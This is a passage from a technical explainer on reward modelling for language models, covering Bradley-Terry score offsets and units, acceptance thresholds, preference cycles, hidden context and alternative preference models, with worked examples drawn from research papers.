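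The two kinds of label weren't interchangeable, though. Differences in rating correlated strongly with preferences (0.90), but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This matches the older finding that comparisons pick up differences that grades miss. The advantage of ratings is that a regression score stays close to the scale the annotators used, so 4 means "perfectly helpful" for every prompt and a developer can filter all the data with one cut-off.

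Training on both comparisons and ratings seems to work better than training on either alone. In the table above, every Bradley-Terry model improved when it started from the ratings model, and then exaggerating the difference between the two sets of weights brought the best one to 94.1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained both kinds of model at once on a shared backbone, with one linear layer for the Bradley-Terry score and another for ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They tested the joint model by using it to pick the best of up to 405 responses to prompts unlike those in training, then scored the picks with a larger reward model. The joint model beat a plain Bradley-Terry model, and its Bradley-Terry score alone did about as well as an average of all its outputs. Averaging two separately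 trained models did worse than the plain model, apparently because the ratings model had too little data to work well alone.

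## What a single score means, and what it does not

A fitted reward model gives a score to any response to any prompt, but its training comparisons contain information only about score differences between responses to the same prompt. The score also depends on factors unrelated to anyone's preferences.

### The offset

Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and add any amount $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. For two responses A and B to that prompt,

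$$\big(r(x, A) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x, B) + C(x)\big) = r(x, A) - r(x, B).$$

The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change it. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, every reward model therefore has equivalents that fit the data equally well but add a different offset to the scores for each prompt. Collecting more comparisons within prompts doesn't rule out any of these equivalents.

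Fang and colleagues explain that a single ranking of all the items requires a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of comparisons links any two items, and that the comparisons then determine the scores up to one additive constant. Statisticians usually set that constant by making the scores sum to zero or by giving one reference item a score of zero. But if people only compare responses to the same prompt, no comparisons link one prompt's responses to another's, so a dataset with 100,000 prompts has at least 100,000 free constants.

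Suppose the responses to prompt 1 score 8 and 7, and those to prompt 2 score −3 and −1. Subtracting 10 from both of prompt 1's scores changes them to −2 and −3 but leaves the difference between them at 1.

| Response | Original score | New score | "Accept above 0", originally | "Accept above 0", now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, A | 8 | −2 | Accept | Reject |
| Prompt 1, B | 7 | −3 | Accept | Reject |
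| Prompt 2, C | −3 | −3 | Reject | Reject |
| Prompt 2, D | −1 | −1 | Reject | Reject |

The model still predicts that 73% of people prefer A to B and that 88% prefer D to C, so comparisons within a prompt cannot distinguish between the two sets of scores. But the acceptance rule now rejects both answers to prompt 1, and the highest-scoring response overall is D instead of A.

A real network has to output some offset. Training on a pair changes the weights $w$ of the final linear layer in proportion to $h_A - h_B$, the difference between the two internal states. If one entry of $h$ records that the prompt is about law, it has the same value for both responses and cancels, so the labels never push its weight in either direction. The weight keeps its random starting value, apart from whatever regularisation does to it. (Training also changes the backbone, which can move the offset as a side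 effect.)

The offset can still carry some information. If people mark down refusals on many prompts, a network with shared weights will probably give low scores to every response on a prompt where all the responses are refusals, which would be sensible. But if the network got this wrong, no label would reveal the mistake. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) reports that the median score varied widely across 100 prompts even with the same model. Some of that variation may come from prompts the policy handles badly and some may be arbitrary, but comparisons within prompts can't separate the two.

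Offsets also cause trouble when developers combine several reward models to reduce errors. Suppose three models score responses A and B to one prompt as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −9 | −10 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.33 |

Two of the three models prefer A, but B has the higher median because model 3's offset lies between the other two. If we took the minimum instead, the choice would depend only on model 1's scores. The offsets don't affect which response has the higher mean, because they add the same amount to both averages. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that medians and minimums are meaningless if the models have different offsets, and they use a centring penalty to align the offsets. Reward models fitted to ratings of single responses don't have this problem.

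### What one unit measures

Score gaps have a unit, because each point multiplies the odds of preference by the same factor. But those odds depend on the labellers as well as the responses. If careful labellers prefer A to B 88% of the time, the gap is 2, but if hurried labellers prefer A only 73% of the time, the gap between the same two responses is 1.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, puts this into a formula. Leaving aside habits such as favouring whichever response comes first, the gap that labellers' choices imply is

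$$\text{gap} = a \cdot \Delta^*,$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the difference in quality that a labeller would see after full deliberation and $a$ is the attention the labeller actually pays. When $a$ is the same for every pair, the fitted scores are the deliberate ones multiplied by $a$. The order is right and only the unit has changed.

A small gap between two scores is therefore ambiguous. If people prefer one response to another 55% of the time, which is a gap of 0.2, the two might be summaries that hardly differ, or one might be correct and the other fluent but misleading in a way that most labellers miss. Xing calls the first kind of pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and argues that the second matters more for AI safety because it would include subtle misbehaviour.

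More labels would measure the 55% more precisely but wouldn't settle which case it is. Xing proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate quality from attention and habit. Separating them requires other data, such as how long people took or where they looked, which Xing illustrates with data from a perceptual task. Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to find out which response is better. That number grows with $1/(a\Delta^*)^2$, so halving attention quadruples it.

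The unit may therefore differ between prompts, even within one reward model. If labellers pay close attention to jokes and skim legal answers, then $a$ is high for jokes and low for legal answers. The scores can still fit every comparison perfectly, because no comparison pairs a joke with a legal answer. A gap of 1 between two legal answers would then represent a larger difference in quality than a gap of 1 between two jokes.

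The unit can differ between reward models for more reasons. Labelling by majority vote, a weaker penalty on large scores, and a longer training run all widen the gaps between scores. Two models can therefore give gaps of 2 and 1 for the same pair of responses and the same people's preferences. Rescaling both models' gaps to match observed choice frequencies gives them a common unit only if the frequencies come from the same people.

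### Which uses survive

Whether any of this matters depends on what someone does with the scores.

| Use | Adding a different offset for each prompt | Doubling every score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt, including best-of-N | No effect | No effect |
| Predicting preferences within a prompt | No effect | Changes the probabilities |
| Training with a KL penalty | Same best policy | Same as halving the penalty |
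| Accepting responses above a fixed score | Changes the verdicts | Changes the verdicts, unless the threshold is 0 |
| Keeping the top tenth of a pooled dataset | Changes the selection | No effect |

The row on training needs a short proof. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

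Adding $C(x)$ to the scores changes a policy's average score by the average of $C(x)$ over the prompts. The policy affects only the responses, so this change is the same for every policy and can't affect which one is best. The same argument applies when comparing two policies' average scores on one set of prompts. In practice, a large offset may still make training noisier until the algorithm learns to subtract it. The proof fails if developers mix in rewards on a fixed scale. For example, if an unfinished response always gets −1, it scores far below finished responses on a prompt where they score around 8, but above them on a prompt where they score around −3.

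If responses to all prompts are pooled, keeping the top-scoring tenth selects partly for good responses and partly for prompts with high offsets. The filtered dataset may contain many cooking questions and almost no tax questions, and this imbalance would not reflect anyone's preferences. The problem is easy to overlook because the output looks reasonable.

A single score gives the least support to the claim that a response is good, because that claim needs a fixed zero and the comparisons don't provide one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer to turn scores into probabilities wherever a system uses those scores as a safety gate or to route requests. The layer would also need the prompt as input. With only the score, it would treat an 8 on one prompt the same as an 8 on another, so its probabilities would be right on average for one mix of prompts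 but wrong when the mix changed.

### Measuring against other responses to the same prompt

The easiest fix is to score a reference response to each prompt and subtract its score. In the example above, if B is the reference for prompt 1, then A scores 1 both before and after the change. This score means that about 73% of people would prefer A to B. The method needs no new labels, and it can support a claim such as "people would probably prefer this answer to the one our current system gives". If the reference is bad, though, beating it proves little. InstructGPT's adjustment, which made human-written answers average zero, is weaker because it subtracts the same constant for every prompt, so the differences between prompts remain.

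Kalayci and colleagues judge a response's score against the scores of the policy's other responses to the same prompt. They wanted to stop sampling as soon as a response was good enough, instead of always drawing N responses. Their benchmark for each prompt is the 99th percentile of the policy's scores on that prompt. A response at or above the benchmark has an "acceptance rate" of 100%. Below it, the acceptance rate is twice the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the response to one at the benchmark. The rate is 54% at one point below the benchmark and 24% at two points below. The procedure estimates the benchmark during sampling by fitting a curve to the scores above the median.

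The test used 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, with 960 responses drawn for each combination. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the procedure needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than a fixed N that reached the same rate. This is good evidence that the anchor makes a usable stopping rule, but not that users would accept the responses, because the same reward model's scores define the acceptance rate. The rate also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score would give 24% where the original scores gave 54%.

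Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, avoid the unit as well. They replace each score with its rank, meaning the probability that a fresh response from the same policy to the same prompt would score lower. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model, as long as ties are negligible. If the best response so far has rank $u$, drawing $N$ more raises the best rank by an average of

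$$(1 - u) - \frac{1 - u^{N+1}}{N + 1}.$$

Four more samples are expected to raise the rank $u$ by 0.066 when it is 0.8, but by only 0.0002 when it is 0.99. A developer can weigh that gain against the extra waiting time and use the same trade-off on every task. The rank is unknown after a handful of samples, so the method predicts it with a regression fitted to other prompts. In simulations, the method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with less sampling and waiting time combined.

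A rank is an even weaker measure of absolute quality than a raw score. The best of a hundred responses has a rank of about 0.99 whether the policy is excellent or very poor. Jacobson and colleagues note that when rewards are already comparable across prompts, such as rewards for correct answers, using ranks optimises relative performance, so someone who cares about average accuracy should keep the original rewards.

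### Comparing across prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts adds the missing links to the comparison graph. In the example above, the original scores put A 9 points above D, which predicts that nearly everyone would prefer A. The new scores put A 1 point below D, which predicts that 27% would. A few judgements between A and D would be enough to tell the two sets of scores apart. Once links like this connect all the prompts, the only thing left undetermined is a single constant added to every score. Pooled filtering is then legitimate, but "accept above 0" still isn't, because the constant determines which scores are above 0.

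Sun and colleagues got gains from such comparisons, but they tested whether the fitted model picked a good response out of 500 to the same prompt. That use never needed the offsets, so the gains don't show that this works. They didn't test a threshold or a pooled filter, and their labels came from a reward model. Human labellers could be asked "Which answer serves its user better?", but they may well disagree more about that than about the usual question.

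### Adding ratings

Ratings of single responses give the scale a zero point directly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry scores give no trustworthy threshold for acceptance. Its reward model instead assigns a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9, and training on a comparison raises the probability that the preferred response has the higher rating. Additional labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" on some responses steer their ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively.

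The 32-billion-parameter model trained without these labels had a calibration error (the average difference between its confidence and how often it was right) of 10.6% on RewardBench. Training with the labels reduced this to 5.2%. The team also had experts pick 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The model trained with the labels mostly scored the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. This is encouraging, but the test left out borderline responses, which an acceptance rule has to handle.

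With the labels, the same model's score rose from 66.1 to 67.3 on a benchmark of answers with a verifiable correct solution, but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The developers suspect the drop was caused by the labels, which were mostly AI-generated, with some manual correction.

Results on a more carefully labelled role-play dataset show how often the top-ranked response can be bad. The test had 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each, and a response picked at random was bad 69% of the time. A plain Bradley-Terry model's top choice was still bad on 46% of the questions. The new model's top choice was bad on 44% without the quality labels and 41% with them. Some questions may have had no good response, in which case even a perfect ranking would put a bad one first.

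Zhang and colleagues, who trained a Bradley-Terry score and a set of ratings on one backbone, offer a theorem that seems to give a threshold. Under their assumptions there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\text{average rating} \ge c \cdot \text{score} - \varepsilon$$

for every response, so a high enough score would guarantee a minimum rating. The assumptions include a limit on the size of the network's internal states, and this limits both the scores and the predicted ratings. Some large $\varepsilon$ then makes the inequality true automatically. The guarantee is therefore only worth something if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the range of the ratings. It also concerns the ratings that the network predicts, which may differ from those that people would give.

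### Letting labellers reject everything

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the question instead. Their labellers can choose response A, response B or neither. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* also had a way to say that neither response was valid, but the researchers used it only to discard pairs. Rho and Lee train on it. They give rejection a fixed score of 0, so that for two responses

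$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{1 + e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject both}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

With scores of 1 and 0, the model predicts that people choose A 58% of the time, B 21% and neither 21%. Subtracting 3 from both scores leaves the odds between A and B unchanged but raises the predicted rejections to 84%. Because this shared offset now affects the likelihood, the labels determine it. A positive score means that people would choose the response over rejection more often than not. The standard can still vary by prompt, since people may forgive a small error in a poem that they would reject in a factual answer.

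Even a correctly placed zero isn't a safe threshold after best-of-N selection. Rho and Lee counted false acceptances, cases where the chosen response scored above 0 but was unacceptable. These rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the chosen responses improved. On a hard prompt nearly every candidate is bad, and each extra candidate adds another chance that a bad response will score too high.

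Their remedy is to raise the threshold with $N$. If $F(t)$ is the share of responses to hard prompts that score below $t$, the threshold $\tau_N$ satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0).$$

For example, if 95% of single responses to hard prompts score below 0, the threshold $\tau_N$ for the best of 16 is the score that 99.7% of single responses fall below. The best of 16 then has a 5% chance of acceptance, the same as a single response at a threshold of 0. In the experiment, $\tau_N$ was 0.60 for 16 samples and 0.75 for 32. Drawing two batches of 16, and checking the best response against the threshold after each, cut false acceptances from 210 to 63. Average quality fell from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. A stricter threshold also rejects some acceptable responses, which may be a reasonable tradeoff where the alternative to accepting a response is to pass the question to a person.

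This is the only one of these repairs that was tested directly on accept-or-reject decisions, but the test was narrow. A small language model continued film reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it more positive than negative. The labels came from the same classifier with random noise added. That noise had exactly the form that the formula assumes, and real labellers' noise would not fit it so well.

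The formula also has the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose half of all people would accept a response, and they see it next to a near copy. Half still reject both, and the rest split evenly, so each response gets 25% of the choices. The fitted score is log(0.25/0.5), or −0.69, so the rule rejects a response that should score 0. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable in their setting but say that similar alternatives would call for a different model. Pairs from one policy are often similar, so this bias seems likely in practice.

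The zero point also moves if developers rebalance the data. Suppose labellers reject both responses 60% of the time, and a developer discards rejections until they make up only 30% of the data. Every score then rises by log(3.5), or 1.25, according to Rho and Lee's formula, so the model accepts responses that should have scored −1. Rho and Lee advise leaving the proportions alone and treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the policy needs work.

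## When people's preferences fit no single score

Training a reward model always produces scores, even if no scores could match the preferences in the data. The misfit raises the loss, but noisy labels do too, so a developer can't distinguish the two problems by the loss alone.

### The cycle test

Suppose again that 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. The log-odds (the natural logarithms of the odds) are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A. They sum to 1.59 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Xing proves that scores can match all the preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop in the comparison graph.

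One half of the proof is simple arithmetic. If the scores exist, each log-odds is a score gap, and the gaps cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

For the other half, we give one reference response a score of 0 and every other response the sum of the log-odds along a chain from it to the reference. If every loop totals zero, all chains from a response to the reference have the same sum, so its score doesn't depend on which chain we pick.

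A comparison graph with no loops passes the test automatically. Most preference datasets have one pair of responses per prompt, so they can't be checked for cycles. The test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, comparisons that form a loop, and enough labels on each pair to estimate its log-odds. Passing it doesn't show that the scores measure quality. If people like a familiar format, that preference adds a fixed amount to the score of each response that uses it, and these amounts cancel around every loop.

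A weaker requirement is that the response that the majority prefers in each pair gets the higher score, whatever the percentages. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that such scores exist, ties aside, if and only if the majorities form no cycle. The example above meets this requirement because the order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities.

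Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which Liu and colleagues use as their basic case. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

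### What the fit returns instead

Pukdee and colleagues, who also derived the margin and connectivity bounds, give a condition on how the data arose. Suppose that for each prompt the winning response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the losing response comes independently from another, $p_-$. Then the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, and the score is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

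For example, a response that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers scores log(6/2), or about 1.10. Conversely, if any set of scores matches people's preferences, some pair of winner and loser distributions could have produced those preferences.

Developers can meet this condition by having a strong language model write all the winners and a weak one write all the losers. The resulting data fit a single score perfectly. But that score measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, and people may care about something else.

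When no scores match, the loss still has a definite minimum. Write $p$ for the true probability that people prefer the first response in a pair, and $\hat p$ for the probability that the model predicts. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from constants, the Bradley-Terry loss is the average over compared pairs of

$$p \log \frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it. If some set of scores fits every preference exactly, the weights make no difference, because the divergence can be zero for all pairs at once. Otherwise, reducing the error on one pair means increasing it on another, and the fit favours the pairs that labellers compared most often.

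Xing's example shows that this can put the wrong response first. Three responses have true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and labellers compare each pair equally often. The observed log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number, so the majority prefers the better response in every pair. C's score is set to 0.

| Pair | True difference | Observed log-odds | Fitted gap | Observed preference, ε = 0.4 | Predicted preference, ε = 0.4 |
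|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | −2ε/3 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | ε | 8ε/3 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 10ε/3 | 88% | 75% |

The fit gives A a score of 8ε/3 and B a score of 10ε/3, so B ranks first. To see why, add up the log-odds round the loop from A to B to C and back, which gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. The fitted gaps must total zero, so the fit has to remove 5ε. For small log-odds, minimising the loss is nearly the same as least squares, which takes an equal 5ε/3 from each pair. That is more than the whole gap between A and B, so the gap changes sign. (The fitted gaps in the table hold for small ε. The predictions for ε = 0.4 come from solving the equations exactly.)

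The result depends on which pairs the labellers compared. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit shrinks A's lead over B by less, and A ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed. With the original equal numbers of comparisons, a million more labels would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

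The log-odds in this example come from Xing's attention formula, in which the observed gap is the true difference multiplied by labellers' attention. A differs more from C than B does, but the difference is harder to notice. This could happen if B and C have the same layout, so that C's mistake stands out when they are side by side, while A presents everything in a different order. If labellers were equally attentive to every pair, the log-odds would be proportional to the true differences and would sum to zero around the loop.

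A more flexible model wouldn't help either, because choices alone can't show whether a 60% majority reflects a small difference in value or a larger one obscured by inattention, as covered in the discussion of units. Even if labellers have no habits such as favouring the first response, any true values that rank the responses as the majorities do can reproduce the data exactly, given suitable levels of attention. Here, the values 2, 1 and 0 fit, and so do 100, 1 and 0.

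Recording how long people take to choose may help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true differences. The same difference moved some people's log-odds six times as much as other people's. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and its average fell from 2.2 seconds for equal bars to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference.

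This result shows that decision times contain information that choices lack, though only a little per choice. It is weaker evidence about texts with hidden differences, because anyone who looked at the bars could see the angle. A labeller who skims two legal answers may decide quickly because they missed the important difference, and the short time would then wrongly suggest a clear case.

### Cycles in real votes

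Xing also looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Here the items are whole models instead of single responses. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, removed the ties (31% of the votes), kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and took the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. A connected graph's number of independent loops equals its links minus its items plus one, so there were 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 loops to check.

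The share of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes, that no set of scores could reproduce was 4.2%. Random noise produces some apparent cycles even when the underlying preferences fit the formula perfectly, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets of that kind. Their average share was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of such datasets would be expected to show a share at least as large as the real one. Compared with the observed percentages, the best scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise, out of the maximum of 1 bit that a vote can carry.

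These votes therefore seem to contain real cycles, but the cycles are small. The finding is also somewhat fragile, since counting ties as half a win for each side raised the probability of a chance result from 0.8% to 6%. Limited attention may be a cause, but the Condorcet paradox shows that combining votes from many people and prompts can also create cycles on its own. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers take more effort to check, and absent for mathematics, but there were too few votes to be confident about either.

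Votes collected inside working apps may fit a single score better than Chatbot Arena's votes do. *Inclusion Arena*, a 2025 paper about a platform that collects such votes, fits a model that gives each item two numbers, one of which is always 1 if the Bradley-Terry formula holds. The fitted values of this number are close to 1 for the platform's own votes and more spread out for Chatbot Arena's. The comparison relies on looking at two scatter plots, so it is suggestive at best.

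Small datasets rarely reveal a cycle, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by assuming that the majority preferences do not form a consistent ranking unless the data rule this out. The test measures how strongly the data contradict a cycle in each set of three items, and the set with the weakest evidence against a cycle determines the result.

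At the usual 5% level, the test statistic must exceed about 4.23. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 comparisons, the statistic is 4.03, so even this result is not quite enough to confirm a consistent ranking. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, and Toyoda leaves sparse or uneven data to future work. Chatbot Arena's 32 models would form 496 pairs, of which Xing could use 74. A typical reward model dataset has one or a few labels per pair, so it is even further from meeting the test's requirements.

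### Mixed populations and hidden context

The labels in a preference dataset usually come from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't show who gave which label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from that input, including the labeller's identity, instructions and mood.

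They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count if every pair is equally likely to be compared. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it is preferred to each of the others, and it is named after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for their positions on each ballot. The ranking follows from the condition we saw in the fit by hand, where training stopped once each response's predicted wins equalled its actual wins. When responses have equal numbers of comparisons, the one with more wins must have the higher score. In Xing's example with ε = 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so B comes first.

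Now suppose response A is better by 1 unit for each of 60% of people, and response B is better by 10 units for each of the other 40%. If everyone picks the response they prefer, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in A's favour. Yet choosing A leaves people 3.4 units worse off on average than choosing B, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The gap would still be 0.41 if B were better by 1,000 units for each person in the minority, because a vote records only which response someone prefers.

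Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US federal aid for students from poorer families. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices therefore gives lower scores to answers that mention the grants. Including the information would only slightly inconvenience the majority, but without it a poorer student might not learn how to pay for college.

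They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The fitted order does match the average benefit if personal tastes vary independently and by the same amount for every response. This condition may roughly hold for two similar summaries, but not for the grant information, which matters a lot to some people and hardly at all to others. Rating each response separately would give the average if everyone used the same scale, but the essay graders described at the start show why this is unlikely.

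Strength of preference can still affect the scores indirectly when there are more than two responses. Suppose 60% of people rank four responses A, B, C, D and 40% rank them B, C, D, A.

| Response | Average win probability |
|---|---|
| A | 60% |
| B | 80% |
| C | 47% |
| D | 13% |

B now ranks above A, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. Comparisons with C and D show how low the minority ranks A, but they also let a developer change the winner by adding two responses that nobody wants to see.

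The majority could make A win by lying. If they report the ranking A, D, C, B, then B's average falls to 40% and A wins with 60%, ahead of D with 53% and C with 47%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid contractors probably have little reason to do this, but users who know that their votes will change a chatbot might.

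### How much the misfit matters

One reply is that cycles are too small to matter. The Chatbot Arena result supports this for whole models. So does *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to an AI judge's comparisons of every pair among 20 models. The judge's preferences were sometimes circular, but after a correction for length, the resulting ranking correlated 96.4% with Chatbot Arena's. A simpler method that compares each model with one fixed opponent reached 95.0%. However, Chatbot Arena also gives each model a single score, so the agreement can't show what such scores leave out.

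Liu and colleagues argue the opposite from theory. Under their assumptions about how people's rankings vary, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This result is less alarming than it seems, because one cycle among three nearly equal responses out of thousands is enough to satisfy it. In their more general case, people draw their rankings from the Luce model, so the percentages for an infinitely large population would fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The cycles arise because majorities in a limited panel of labellers can differ from those in the whole population. In their simulation with three responses, about 6% of randomly chosen mixtures of rankings produced a cycle.

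Small cycles can also cause large mistakes. In Xing's example, B overtakes A no matter how small ε is. The misfit adds very little to the loss, but it changes which response best-of-N selection would return.

A Bradley-Terry fit may rank responses in the wrong order when a single score can match the majority preference in every pair but not the percentages. Sun and colleagues argue that order is all you need to pick the best response, but their argument assumes that a true score exists. Their alternative of classifying winners and losers doesn't help here either, because it learns how often a response wins, and B wins more often than A.

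A common score can also be defended as a reasonable vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda count averages each person's percentile rank for a response, so nobody gains influence by having more extreme feelings. They add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the four-response example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%, and many people would consider B the fairer winner.

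This defence works best for matters of taste. It is much weaker when labellers have missed an error, since winning the vote doesn't make an answer correct. Real datasets also don't compare every pair equally often, so the result may not be a true Borda count. The voters are whoever labelled the data, such as InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, and users of the finished system may have quite different preferences.

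### General preference models

If one number per response is too few, a model can give each response several. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that turns each response into a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, $(a, b)$, and the log-odds that people prefer response 1 to response 2 are

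$$a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2.$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, the log-odds are $a_1 - a_2$, the ordinary score gap. If three responses have vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. Vectors with enough dimensions can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of responses.

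The network still processes each response only once. An older kind of pairwise model processes two responses together, so comparing every pair among 100 responses would take 4,950 runs, or 9,900 if each pair is run in both orders to cancel out any effect of order.

Zhang and colleagues built artificial preference cycles from UltraFeedback. The general model predicted every preference in them correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63% right, which the researchers describe as close to guessing. A single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model could get no more than 67% right.

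Results on ordinary test data are less clear. The general model scored 82.3 on RewardBench, against 74.9 for a Bradley-Terry model with the same 2-billion-parameter backbone. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. RewardBench tests only one pair of responses per prompt, and a single pair can't form a cycle. The improvement must therefore come from something other than modeling cyclic preferences, perhaps the way the general model limits the size of its outputs.

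*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary score gap to the general model's output. They show that a general model with vectors of fixed length can't always represent a response that beats everything else when the others form a complicated cycle. A separate score fixes this, because it can be as large as necessary. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter backbone on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model mostly has to pick the best of four responses.

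| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.10 |
| General preference model | 70.08 |
| Score plus cyclic part | 70.95 |

The gain is less than one point. Removing one component from a larger version of the combined model raised its score to 71.25, so differences of this size may just reflect small design choices.

In 12 matched comparisons, Zhang and colleagues' policies won more often against a reference model when trained on the general model than when trained on Bradley-Terry scores. Training on the general model also made their answers longer, and after a correction for length, these policies did worse than the Bradley-Terry ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

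The larger drawback is that a response no longer has its own score. A developer has to choose opponents to rank responses against, and different opponents may give a different order. One solution is Nash learning, which trains a policy to do as well as possible against the strongest opposing policy. Liu and colleagues show that, ties aside, this policy settles on one response only if a majority prefers that response to each of the others. In the three-way Condorcet example, it would give each response a third of the time. This preserves some variety where opinions differ, but it doesn't help someone who needs a fixed standard for filtering data.

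General preference models don't solve the problem of hidden differences either. They can reproduce the observed percentages in Xing's example exactly, including the 60% for A over C, but you can't tell from that figure that A is much better.

### Distributions of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one scale but predict a range of scores for each response. One version predicts an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

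$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, whose model is similar, proves that the Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of this approach.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where some labellers had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The data given to the models didn't show which criterion each label was based on. The team used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

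| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

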